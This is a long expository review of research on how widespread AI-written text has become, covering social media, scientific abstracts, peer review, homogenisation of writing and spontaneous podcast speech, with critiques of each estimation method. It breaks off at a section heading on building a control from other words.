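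Model-written posts could make up a larger share of what people see on social media than of what is posted, if they attract more reactions and platforms promote posts that do. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated With Greater Engagement and Productivity*, examined 995,629 LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026. They used the open Pangram detector to score each post from 0 (human) to 1 (model-written). A post that scored 0.1 higher than the same author's other posts received 1.5% more reactions and comments. Most of this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for features of the posts, mainly that higher-scoring posts were longer and contained fewer links. Authors whose average score rose by at least 0.1 also posted 10.7% more often in the second half of the period, which adds to the supply of model-written posts.

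These results are correlations. An author who particularly wants a post to do well may both work harder on it and ask a model for help. Even if the association were entirely causal, the effect would be modest, since moving from 0 to 1 on the scale corresponds to about 16% more engagement.

Comparing posts by the same author also leaves out differences in audience size between authors, which affect what readers see. When Wu and colleagues compared all posts without adjustments, a higher AI score went with more comments but slightly less engagement overall. After they adjusted for follower numbers and posting dates, a higher score went with more overall engagement, so people who rely heavily on models may simply have smaller followings. The study therefore gives authors a reason to use AI, but it doesn't show that model-written posts get a larger share of people's attention than their share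 of all posts.

The detector put 23.2% of the recent posts in its top category, "AI-generated", but also 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT. Correcting for these false positives gives a true share of about 18% if the detector catches every model-written post, or about 25% if it catches 72% of them, as in the test on English texts.

### The missing reading records

Nobody has yet measured how much model-written text individual non-users read. An average across all readers is a poor substitute, because a study of second-hand influence needs data on how exposure differs between people. Someone who reads two national newspapers and someone who scrolls through LinkedIn every morning could differ tenfold or more in how much model-written text they read.

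Researchers can collect such records. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) analysed a month of people's browsing data and found that around six in ten had visited a search page with an AI-generated summary. A similar panel could supply what the existing counts lack if researchers ran a detector on every page participants opened, recorded how long each page stayed on the screen, and logged participants' own chatbot use. They would need the chatbot logs to tell which participants were non-users.

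Browsing records would still leave out private messages, much of what people read in phone apps, and conversation. Most texts from friends are too short for the open version of Pangram, which needs at least 50 words. To study speech, researchers would need recordings or transcripts and a way to tell whether the speaker had taken the words from a model.

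## What do word counts in scientific papers and peer reviews show?

Researchers have measured the effect of models on vocabulary most thoroughly in scientific writing. Journals and preprint servers hold millions of dated abstracts from before and after ChatGPT, and some conferences publish their peer reviews, the reports in which researchers judge submitted papers. With this much text, researchers can track how many abstracts contain a word and estimate how much model use would account for the change, without having to decide whether a model wrote any particular abstract.

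### Excess vocabulary

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, analysed 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they calculated the share of abstracts containing it in 2021 and in 2022, then extended a straight line through those two shares to 2024. The word's excess is its actual 2024 share minus the projected share. They left 2023 out of the projection because models could already have affected that year's abstracts.

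Suppose a word appeared in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.1% in 2022. A straight line through those two values predicts 1.3% for 2024. If the word actually appears in 4%, the gap is 2.7 percentage points and the ratio is about 3. The ratio highlights rare words and the gap highlights common ones, as in Juzek's lists. For example, "delves" was 28 times as frequent in 2024 as its earlier trend predicted, while the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted.

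Kobak and colleagues ran the same calculation for earlier years to see how much vocabulary normally changes. "Zika" reached 40 times its predicted frequency in 2017, but no word exceeded its predicted frequency by more than one percentage point between 2013 and 2019. The Covid pandemic then produced up to 190 excess words in a single year, almost all of them content words such as "remdesivir". In 2024 there were 454 excess words. Of these, 379 were style words, mostly verbs, and new research topics can't easily explain a rise in style words such as "crucial".

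If 5.2 percentage points more abstracts contain "potential" than expected, and models are the reason, then models helped to write at least 5.2% of abstracts. The true share should be higher, since many abstracts edited by models won't contain that word. Kobak and colleagues therefore counted abstracts that contain at least one word from a group. They used one group of 291 rare words and another of ten common ones, including "crucial" and "insights". The shares of abstracts containing them were 13.6 and 13.4 points higher than expected, respectively. They averaged the two gaps and concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts. This minimum was about 5% for authors in the United Kingdom and 41% for computational papers from China.

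### The mixture estimator

Weixin Liang and colleagues introduced a different method in 2024, which Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, describes in full. It treats a collection of texts as a blend of human and model writing and solves for the proportions. For a single word,

observed share = (1 − a) × human share + a × model share,

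where a is the fraction of texts that a model wrote or edited. This has the same form as the correction for detector errors, and solving for a gives

a = (observed share − human share)/(model share − human share).

The human share comes from texts written before ChatGPT, and the model share comes from texts that researchers generate with a model. If a word is in 1% of human texts and 11% of model texts, and researchers now find it in 3% of texts, then a = (3 − 1)/(11 − 1), or 20%.

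For the same word, the excess method would give a lower bound of only 2%, because it uses only the numerator of the fraction. The mixture estimator can give an estimate, but only if researchers know how often models use the word, which depends on the model and the prompt.

Liang's full version combines many words and works on sentences. From the adjectives in a sentence x, it estimates P(x), how probable the sentence would be in human writing, and Q(x), how probable it would be in model writing. The estimate is the value of a that makes the whole collection most probable, which means maximising

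Σ log[(1 − a)P(x) + aQ(x)]

over all the sentences. To test this, the researchers mixed human reviews from before ChatGPT with model-written ones in known proportions. The method recovered the proportions with an error below 2.4 percentage points.

### From one abstract in seven to nine papers in ten

Estimates of how much scholarly writing was LLM-assisted in 2024 were mostly between 5% and 25%. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) compared the studies available at the time and put the share at around 10% of all papers published in 2024, perhaps slightly more. Liang's estimates were higher for computer science, where the LLM-modified share of arXiv abstracts reached about 23% by September 2024, compared with 9% in the Nature group of journals.

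*Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) used the excess method and found signs of model use in 15.3% of the field's abstracts in 2024, rising to 26.9% in 2025. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) used Liang's approach on arXiv computer science papers from 2025 and estimated the model share at 28.2% in literature reviews and 18.9% in other papers.

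The newest estimate is far higher. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, examined the full text of 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers and found signs of model assistance in 89% of those from December 2025, compared with 52% for all of 2024 and 19% for all of 2023.

Part of the increase comes from a better method. Holzwarth and colleagues started from the mixture formula but did not ask a model to write anything. Whatever share of model texts contains a word, it can't be more than 100%, so putting 100% in the formula gives the lowest value of a that fits the data:

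a ≥ (observed share − human share)/(1 − human share).

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against a predicted 33%. The new formula divides this 17-point gap by the 67% of abstracts not predicted to contain the word, which gives a model-edited share of at least 25%. The researchers then searched for groups of words so common that nearly every model-edited text should contain at least one. The formula assumes that 100% of model-edited texts do, which is almost true for such a group, so the lower bound should be close to the real share. For abstracts from 2024, this method gives 31%, more than twice the earlier estimate of 13.5%, although the two collections of abstracts differ somewhat.

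The 89% is the share of papers in which a model edited any part of the text, not the share of text that models wrote. Longer papers offer more opportunities for such edits. When the researchers looked only at random 255-word stretches, the December 2025 figure was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

Estimates also vary with the texts that researchers use to represent model writing. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two mixture studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 produced estimates of 18% and 35%.

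### If people change how they write

All of these methods use past texts to estimate how often people would use a word now, which assumes that human writing has followed its previous trend. In the earlier example, the invented word appeared in 1% of texts before ChatGPT and now appears in 3%, which gave an estimate of 20% model use. But the word would also appear in 3% of texts if nobody used a model and people had tripled their own use of it. If people's own rate had instead doubled to 2%, model use would be a = (3 − 2)/(11 − 2), or 11%. The word count can't distinguish between these cases.

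If non-users pick up a word from the papers they read, the estimators count their writing as model text. The estimate of direct use then includes second-hand influence and is too high. Kobak and colleagues' figure of "at least 13.5%" is a lower bound on direct use only if such borrowing is negligible.

This matters more for the newest estimates, because they rely on groups of words that were already very common. In one part of their analysis, Holzwarth and colleagues used a fixed group of 251 words. In 2025, 95% of papers contained at least one of them, and the estimate of model use was 68%, which implies that the old trend predicted about 84% of papers would contain one. If reading model-edited papers had raised the share among papers written without a model from 84% to 90%, the correct estimate would be (95 − 90)/(100 − 90), or 50%, which is 18 points lower. The researchers also tested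 their method on simulated texts and recovered the true share of model use to within two points, but the simulated humans never changed their vocabulary, so the test doesn't address this problem.

Both teams acknowledge the limitation and expect borrowing to be smaller and slower than direct editing. That seems right for 2023, because an author could paste an abstract into ChatGPT on the day it launched but could pick up words from edited papers only after those papers appeared. The argument is weaker for late 2025, when most new biomedical papers contained traces of model editing.

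Surveys offer a better check because they don't depend on word frequencies. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents said they used models for writing assistance. Their estimate from word frequencies for that year was 77%. The respondents weren't all biomedical authors, and people probably under-report their use, but the rough agreement suggests that non-users aren't borrowing models' words on a large scale.

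Human writing can also change for reasons unrelated to models. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed all 14,262 papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction since 1982. The papers' words had been getting longer and their prose harder to read, and this change began to accelerate slightly before ChatGPT could have affected it. A straight-line projection removes only a steady trend, so it would miss this kind of acceleration. However, these readability measures don't show that use of the words models favour was accelerating too.

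*Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) raises the possibility that some authors, especially those from countries where English is not the main language, write "underscore" because they keep seeing it in academic papers and take it to be normal. Holzwarth and colleagues' data are compatible with this. The share of papers containing at least one marker word rose from 79% in 2022 to 95% in 2025 outside the mainly English-speaking countries, but only from 92% to 96% within them. However, people writing in a second language have more reason both to copy published phrasing and to ask a model for help, so the comparison can't distinguish second-hand influence from direct use of a model.

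Very common words might help separate direct AI use from borrowing from other people's writing. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that "the" and "of" have become less frequent in abstracts, and that most models avoid them. An author may well copy a striking verb from a colleague's paper, but is less likely to copy a slightly lower frequency of "the". If estimates of AI use based on these common words were clearly lower than estimates based on "underscore", that would suggest borrowing. It would not prove it, because people can imitate a style without noticing, and the result would still depend on knowing which models authors used.

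### Why did "delve" decline?

*Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracked words in the abstracts of 1.29 million arXiv papers from 2018 to 2024. In March and April 2024, several research teams published lists of words that ChatGPT overuses, including "intricate", "realm" and "pivotal", and these words began to appear less often in April. "Significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising, while "is" and "are", which it tends to remove, kept falling.

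Geng and Trotta think the publicity gave certain words a bad reputation, and that authors kept using models but removed those words or chose outputs without them. Authors can also tell the model which words to avoid. When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini not to use four of the words, it used them less often but didn't stop completely. "Significant" is too ordinary to arouse suspicion, and the paper that identified it had attracted less attention.

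Leiter, Belouadi and colleagues (2024) found a similar decline in a sample of 7,144 arXiv papers and suggested another cause, that newer models have different preferences. They pointed to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline had started by then.

The timing suggests that GPT-4o did not start the decline in "delve", but an earlier change of models could have. Yakura and colleagues' figures show that GPT-4-turbo, released in late 2023, already added the word much less often than GPT-3.5-turbo did. Authors who switched to it would have used "delve" less before GPT-4o existed, without trying to avoid it.

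Later evidence is inconclusive. "Underscore" is also widely known as an AI word, but *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* found that it kept rising in 2025 while "delve" fell. Being known as an AI word is therefore not enough on its own to make authors drop it. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) suggests that "underscore" is more acceptable in academic prose and that authors are more likely to replace "delve" when they revise.

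Word choice in published papers seems to change as the models change. According to *Beyond Via*, newer models such as GPT-5 tend to use "via" and "beyond" in titles, and these words rose clearly above their expected frequency only in 2025.

*LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) compared computer science abstracts in successive three-year periods and found many more style words that rose and then fell in 2022–2025 than in any earlier period, so ordinary changes in fashion are a poor explanation. Writers avoiding these words and newer models dropping them would each produce this pattern, and probably both contributed. Researchers could help separate the two by tracking words that newer models have dropped but nobody has publicised as signs of AI writing. If those words fell as quickly as "delve", avoidance would not be needed to explain the decline.

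Avoidance biases the estimates in the opposite direction from borrowing. An author who deletes "delve" from a model's draft hides direct use. A non-user who avoids the word makes it rarer in human writing than it used to be, which also makes the estimate of model use too low. Holzwarth and colleagues say it is unclear whether avoidance or borrowing has the stronger effect.

### Models in peer review

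Peer reviews show a similar rise. Liang estimated that models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text of reviews at several AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release. In reviews for ICLR, a large machine learning conference, a sentence was about 35 times as likely to contain "meticulous" in 2024 as before. Reviews for the Nature journals showed no significant increase at that time.

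The detector Pangram classified 21% of about 75,000 reviews for ICLR 2026 as model-generated, and many more as edited or partly written by models. Abdulhai and colleagues compared around 9,000 of the model-generated reviews with 9,000 human ones, from papers that had received one of each. They used GPT-4o to list the strengths and weaknesses in each review. Human reviewers were 32% more likely to praise a paper's clarity, 58% more likely to criticise its clarity, and 32% more likely to comment on its relevance. The model-generated reviews were more than twice as likely to discuss reproducibility, and 84% more likely to discuss whether a method would work at a larger scale.

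The model-generated reviews also gave higher scores. The paper's abstract reports a difference of one point, but the averages in its results are 4.43 and 4.13, a difference of 0.3.

Both reviews in each pair are of the same paper, so these gaps can't be explained by differences between papers, but they might be explained by who wrote the reviews. Someone who has a model write a review may be busier or less expert, and may have given a different score even without the model.

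The same caution applies to that study's essay-writing experiment. The researchers asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a model. About half of the 55 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled the control group's. The rise in neutral essays came from the heavy users, who also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, though they were just as satisfied with them. Since participants chose how much to use the model, people with weaker opinions may have been more inclined to let it write.

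Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, ran a randomised trial at ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference. They took 16,877 papers whose authors were willing to let reviewers make limited use of models, and randomly moved 10% to a policy that banned it. On a six-point scale, scores averaged 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 without it, and acceptance rates were nearly identical. Reviews were about 7% longer when reviewers could use models.

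This is good evidence that such a ban makes little difference to scores, but weaker evidence about how a model-written review affects them, because many reviewers ignored the ban. In a sample, Pangram classified 59% of reviews as human-written for papers moved to the ban and 37% for papers under the permissive policy. Apparent model use therefore differed by only 22 percentage points between the two groups, so any effect of model-written reviews on scores would appear at roughly a fifth of its true size.

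### Can such reviews change authors who use no model?

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) identified 8,015 papers at ICLR 2026 with at least one human review and at least one AI review, more than two in five of the papers reviewed. An author who has never used a chatbot may therefore have had to respond to a model's criticisms, believing a colleague wrote them.

The most direct effect would be on the paper itself. If a review asks for more detail on reproducibility, the author will often add it and may cut something else to make room. Over several rounds of submission, authors may also learn which qualities reviewers reward and plan their next study around them. That would be second-hand influence on what scientists consider good research, which matters more than whether they write "delve". Authors could also pick up vocabulary from reviews, but they read far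 more papers than reviews.

Reviewers who do not use models may still read model-written reviews. At ICLR, reviewers see each other's reports and can change their scores after a paper's authors reply. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, found that in 2025 about half of the ratings that were more than 2.5 points below a paper's other ratings went up during this stage. A generous model-written review could therefore lead a reviewer who used no model to raise their score. But the replies may also have persuaded reviewers, and Arbuzov and colleagues did not examine which reviews came from models.

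The effect may be limited. Among the 8,015 papers with both human and AI reviews, human scores ranked a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI scores. The people making the decisions may have given the AI reviews less weight, or the AI scores may have been a poorer guide to paper quality. Some authors also recognise AI-written reviews and may take their advice less seriously. Authors accused 58 ICLR reviews of being AI-written, and Pangram flagged 50 of these, but that is a tiny share of the roughly 16,000 reviews it flagged.

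Nobody seems to have measured whether model-written reviews change authors who don't use a model. Kim and colleagues describe the closest result, a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025 in which 27% of the reviewers who received a model's feedback on their draft reviews revised them. Authors hoping for acceptance have a much stronger reason to comply than these reviewers, who could ignore the feedback without consequence.

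Kim and colleagues leave the effect of reviews on authors' revisions to future work, but researchers could study it using their trial. Papers were randomly assigned to the ban, and those under it received fewer model-written reviews. Researchers could compare the submitted and final versions of accepted papers in both groups and count additions on topics that model-written reviews emphasise, such as reproducibility. Random assignment would balance the authors' own use of models between the groups. To find the effect on non-users, researchers would also need to know which authors had written and revised their papers without a model.

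## Is writing becoming more alike, including among people who write unaided?

Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of style or content across a body of texts. If thousands of authors start using "underscore", their papers may still differ as much as before in every other way. To detect homogenisation, researchers have to measure how much texts differ from each other, and the usual measures can give conflicting results for the same texts.

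### How researchers measure variety

One approach is to score every text on some feature of style, such as sentence length, and calculate the variance of the scores, which is their average squared distance from the mean. A low variance means the texts resemble each other on that feature. They could still become more alike on features that nobody scored. Variance also stays the same if everyone changes by the same amount, for example if every writer's sentences grow by three words.

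Researchers can also measure the average similarity between texts. Software called an encoder turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Researchers then calculate the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. They average this over many pairs of texts.

With some encoders, the average similarity between texts depends heavily on their length. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined Liu's earlier study of 6.06 million Reddit comments. That study found that comments by conservatives on one political forum became more alike after ChatGPT's release, relative to their previous trend, while comments by liberals on another forum changed much less. Liu and Shu cut each of 20,000 long comments to 10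 words and to 150 words. The average similarity was 0.904 for the short versions and 0.968 for the long ones, a difference eight times as large as the rise reported in the earlier study.

Liu and Shu then ran a placebo test, replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length. This removed any real change in what people wrote but still reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. The conservatives' comments had been getting shorter until 2022 and then stopped, and in the earlier study this looked like convergence. When Liu and Shu compared only comments of similar length, they found no significant difference between the two groups.

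Other studies may have the same problem. Liu and Shu reviewed twelve that track similarity over time and found none that clearly adjusted for length. Randomised experiments are safer, because changes in length over the years can't affect them. For example, Doshi and Hauser found that people who received a story idea from a model wrote more similar stories, and this finding held up when Liu and Shu repeated the analysis with three encoders.

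Similarity also rises when people write about the same topic. Across 30 major US political events, Reddit comments became more alike in the week of the event and the week after, and the effect had gone by the sixth week. But similar wording doesn't require similar ideas. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) found that code submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data science website, became more alike in its literal wording, but found no evidence that contestants' approaches to the problems had converged.

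Researchers also measure vocabulary diversity. The simplest measure, the type-token ratio, is the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. The ratio falls as a text gets longer because words recur, so many studies use measures that adjust for length. One of these, MTLD, is the average number of consecutive words in a text before the ratio drops below 0.72.

These scores describe the variety within a text, which can rise while texts become more alike. Suppose each of 100 writers has a different pet adjective and uses it four times. A model that replaces three of those uses with "crucial", "pivotal" and "vital" makes every text more varied, but all 100 texts now share three words. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found something like this when models rewrote personal narratives. The vocabulary became substantially more diverse but less specific to the speaker.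 *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) also found slightly higher diversity in articles that models had revised, and Wikipedia's own vocabulary has become more varied over time.

### Did variety fall after ChatGPT?

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026, studies homogenisation in more than 880,000 texts. These include three collections tracked over time: 318,490 stories from a Reddit creative writing forum, 379,583 local news articles from the website Patch, and 80,238 computer science abstracts from arXiv. The data run from 2018 to November 2024, except for Patch, where they end in November 2023.

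The researchers scored each text on five features of complexity, including the type-token ratio, the number of words that occur only once, and the distance between grammatically linked words. They calculated the variance of each feature for each month and averaged the five variances. They then fitted each collection with a trend line that could jump at ChatGPT's release and change slope afterwards.

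| Collection | Variance before release | Sudden change at release | Variance after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | Falling | None detected | Falling nearly three times as fast |
| Patch articles | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Falling |
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | None detected | Falling |

Variance declined in all three collections after the release, but it dropped suddenly only at Patch. Models are a doubtful explanation for that drop because contributors would have had to adopt ChatGPT almost at once. Sourati and colleagues suggest that journalists' style may have changed because they read and imitated model-written text. That would be second-hand influence, but imitation should build up gradually. A change in who wrote for Patch, or in how the site edited articles, could also produce a sudden drop.

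The researchers also tested whether the share of texts that the detector Binoculars flagged as model-written helped predict later variance, beyond what past variance predicted. It did for arXiv and Reddit, but not for Patch. The Reddit result is fragile because the test used the previous 20 months of both series, so the researchers had to estimate about 40 coefficients from about 60 monthly values.

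The gradual decline is more convincing because it appeared in three very different kinds of writing. But variety among arXiv abstracts was already shrinking, so models can account for at most the acceleration. Text length may also matter, since several of the five features depend on it and would vary less if texts became more uniform in length.

### What happens when a model rewrites a text?

In a separate experiment, Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv abstracts from before ChatGPT, using neutral instructions such as to rephrase the text or improve its grammar. Their main finding was that rewriting reduced the variance in complexity by 21% to 50%.

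In the main table, the variance in text complexity fell in eleven of twelve combinations of model, instruction and type of text, by between 16% and 51%. It rose by 23% in the other, where Llama corrected the grammar of arXiv abstracts. Rewriting therefore usually makes texts more uniform in complexity, but the effect depends on the model and the request.

Sourati and colleagues conclude that the rewriting preserved meaning, because 87% of the rewritten texts had a similarity above 0.95 to their originals. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how unrelated texts score on the same encoder. On one of the encoders Liu and Shu tested, random pairs of Reddit comments averaged 0.92. Four of Sourati's team also read 20 pairs and rated nearly all very similar. But Abdulhai and colleagues found that models changed the meaning of the essays they revised.

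Rewriting also removed clues about the writer. The researchers trained software to predict traits such as personality, gender and political party from original texts, then tested it on the rewritten versions. Its score fell by an average of about six to seven points on a 100-point accuracy scale, though it still did better than chance. With the rewritten texts, the software was more likely to misclassify writers as older, male and, for speeches by members of the US Congress, Democrats.

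Some of the links between words and traits that the paper describes as weakened barely changed. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell from 0.064 to 0.055, a tiny drop that made it statistically insignificant. The software's lower accuracy is better evidence that clues were lost.

The rewriting experiment shows how using a model directly changes a text, but it can't show whether people who write without a model now write differently, or how much of the decline on Reddit and arXiv came from models.

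### News and new web pages

Words that AI models overuse have become more common in online news in many languages. Juzek took the 20 content words that GPT-4.1-mini most overused in each of 34 languages, ranked by log prevalence ratio, and compared their frequency in online news from 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. On average, these words became 15.1% more common, while comparison words, which the model used about as often as journalists do, became 4.5% less common. The overused words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight.

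The change varied widely by language, with increases of 88.9% in Romanian, 70.8% in German and 25.5% in English, but decreases of 33.2% in Persian and 29.9% in Japanese. Juzek suspects that some of this variation comes from changes in which news sites the collection covers, but can't correct for it because the data don't identify the source of each sentence. The result also depends on the length of the word list. The average increase was 9.9% with the top 50 words instead of the top 20.

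This increase could have happened even if no journalist had started using these words more in their own writing. If models wrote 5% of English articles and used these words six times as often as people do, the words' overall frequency would rise by 25% (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 6 = 1.25), about what Juzek found for English. The increase also doesn't mean that news has become more uniform, as Juzek points out, because a few words can spread while the rest of the language stays as varied as before.

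Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025), in *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, compared roughly 30,000 news articles from 2018 with a similar number from 2024, looking for both a rise in style words and a fall in vocabulary diversity. Style words from Kobak and colleagues' list of excess vocabulary rose from 0.230% to 0.347% of the text, an increase of about half. Vocabulary diversity did not fall. Two of the three diversity measures changed no more than would be expected between random halves of a single year's articles, and the third, MTLD, rose from 214 to 255.

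The rise in MTLD, a measure of lexical diversity, could come from models, since they tend to replace repeated words. Fitterer and colleagues doubt that such measures can detect homogenisation across a large collection of texts. With two years of data, they also can't separate the effect of models from a trend that began before ChatGPT.

Evidence from the wider web is also mixed. For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled newly published English web pages each month from August 2022 to May 2025 and classified them with Pangram, an AI-text detector. Pages classified as AI-written or AI-assisted were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other pages were (average cosine similarity of 0.0701 versus 0.0526). Pages across the whole sample also tended to be more similar in months with more AI text (correlation of 0.47).

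For style, the correlation was 0.24, which could easily be due to chance. Dolezal and colleagues measured style by the overlap in three-character sequences between pages, which is crude and partly reflects topic, so they could have missed a real change. In their survey of US adults, however, 83% leaned towards agreeing that individual writing styles are disappearing online.

The correlation for meaning is also weaker evidence than it looks. The share of AI text rose for most of the period, so anything else that changed steadily over those years would correlate with it. AI pages may also be more alike because people use models for certain kinds of writing, such as marketing.

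### The composition problem

Even if models did cause the increase in similarity, human writers may not have changed at all. A collection becomes more uniform when uniform texts enter it. Suppose models write 30% of the texts in a collection, and that model texts have half the variance of human texts and the same mean. If the human variance is 1, the total is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

The variance has fallen by 15%, though every human writer writes exactly as before.

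The same reasoning applies to average similarity. Suppose that 35% of new web pages are AI pages, as Dolezal and colleagues estimate for mid-2025, and that the similarity between an AI page and a human page is on average halfway between the two scores the team reported. Average similarity across all pages would then rise from 0.0526 to 0.0587, or 12%, even if the human pages did not change.

Composition can also hide homogenisation. If p is the share of model texts, V_H and V_M are the variances of human and model texts, and D is the gap between their means, then

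total variance = (1 − p)V_H + pV_M + p(1 − p)D².

The last term was zero in the earlier example because the means were equal. If model texts scored one human standard deviation higher on average, that term would add 0.3 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.21, and the total would be 1.06. The collection would look more varied than before, even though 30% of it came from an unusually uniform source.

Sourati and colleagues' main results combine all texts, so the decline they found could come from the share of texts that models rewrote, even if unaided writing did not change. If models had rewritten 30% of the texts and cut the variance among those texts by 21% to 50%, total variance would fall by 6% to 15%, provided that rewriting did not change the mean.

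*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) looked for traces of authors' native languages in paper abstracts. The traces were weaker in abstracts from after the arrival of AI models, but this drop was smaller than the one caused by having a model rewrite every abstract. This is what one would expect if some authors used models and the rest wrote as before, although it doesn't rule out a smaller change among the rest.

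Removing the texts that a detector flags and tracking the variance of the rest is a poor remedy. Detectors miss many texts that a person wrote and a model edited, and Binoculars, the one Sourati and colleagues used, misses most of them. Some of these texts would therefore remain in the supposedly human sample. Also, if an unaided writer started to write like a model, a detector would be more likely to flag their work, so the filter could remove the change that researchers were looking for.

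### Finding writers who had no help

It is safer to use texts written under conditions that make clear whether a model was involved. Fitterer and colleagues recommend comparing writing produced without a model in a controlled setting to writing from before models were common. A brief search found no study that makes this comparison with supervised or handwritten texts.

The studies closest to this question use coursework that students wrote unsupervised. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) found that students' reports had moved towards a mixture of expert and model style. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) found that essays for an online course became longer and less varied in vocabulary, and contained more words associated with models. By contrast, a study described by the University of Warwick found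 that students used a wider range of words after ChatGPT's launch. It also found that the use of "delve" and "intricate" rose sharply until 2024 and fell steeply in 2025. The students' own use of models is the most likely explanation for most of these changes, since they could consult one whenever they liked.

Supervised exams without internet access would largely prevent students from using a model to write their answers. Researchers could compare answers to similar questions from 2019 and 2026, measuring how often they use words that models favour and how much the answers differ from one another. Handwritten work done at home wouldn't be enough, because a student can copy out a chatbot's answer. Transcription would also need care, because software that uses a language model to read messy handwriting might replace an unusual word with a more predictable one.

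A student who writes an exam unaided may still have used a chatbot all year and picked up its style. A change in exam writing between 2019 and 2026 would therefore combine the effects of students' own chatbot use with second-hand influence. No change would be easier to interpret, because it would suggest that both effects are small, at least in exams.

Keystroke records could extend this to everyday writing. Software that logs each key press and its timing would reveal pasted passages, and long stretches of steady typing with few corrections could suggest copying from another screen. But few people have such records from before ChatGPT, so most comparisons would have to start later.

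To isolate second-hand influence, researchers would need writers they had verified as non-users, preferably through device or account records rather than surveys. A good design would follow these non-users over time, with their pre-2022 writing as a baseline, and test whether those who read more model output changed more. This would avoid comparing them with users, who tend to be younger.

In a trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, participants without access to a model wrote essays that varied widely, while heavy users' essays clustered tightly. But all the unaided essays were written after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether people's writing used to be even more varied. In a 2021 experiment by Roemmele, cited by Fitterer and colleagues, reading machine-generated text before writing influenced the content and sentence structure of what people wrote. Exposure to machine-generated text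 can therefore change unaided writing, at least in the short term.

Any study of unaided writers should track both the average score and the variance, because a spreading habit can make writing look more diverse. Suppose a fifth of unaided writers pick up a habit from models that raises their score by one standard deviation. By the formula above, the variance rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.16, or 16%. Once everyone has picked up the habit, the variance is back where it started, but the average is one standard deviation higher.

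## Has unscripted speech picked up the words that models favour?

Unscripted speech is better than writing for detecting changes in people's own vocabulary, because speakers choose each word in a fraction of a second and can't paste in a sentence from ChatGPT. If "delve" becomes more common in unscripted conversation, speakers are producing it themselves, though they could have picked it up from a chatbot, an edited paper or a friend.

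Podcasts are a large record of people talking, with dates. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation*, Yakura noticed saying "delve" more often about a year after ChatGPT came out, and wondered whether other people were too. The latest version of the resulting study, from July 2026, covers more than 800,000 podcast episodes.

### Filtering out scripted talk

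Yakura and colleagues started with 1,407,131 English-language podcast episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026. The episodes came from shows about science and technology, education, business and sports, and from a general sample of other shows.

The first filter used software that tells voices apart to keep only episodes with at least two speakers and four exchanges in a ten-minute stretch from the middle. This removed monologues, but two hosts reading out the news would still pass, so three people listened to clips from 399 episodes and noted filler words, hesitations, repetitions and corrections, which are rare when somebody reads aloud. Five or more in 30 seconds counted as a sign of spontaneous speech. The second filter was a classifier trained on these ratings, which was right about 90% of the time on episodes it had not seen. A total of 824,634 episodes passed both filters.

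The second filter should also keep out most synthetic voices. Language Log's *AI Spontaneities?* (2026) argues that AI can imitate fluent reading increasingly well but still can't imitate spontaneous conversation.

The researchers transcribed every episode with the same software, because a change in software could look like a change in how people talk. YouTube's own transcripts, for example, show an unnatural rise in "um" from around May 2020, probably because YouTube changed its transcription software. The researchers also used a model to check what the words meant in context, so that a mention of Taylor Swift would not count as a use of "swift". For each word, they then calculated the share of episodes that contained it each month.

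### Building a control from other words

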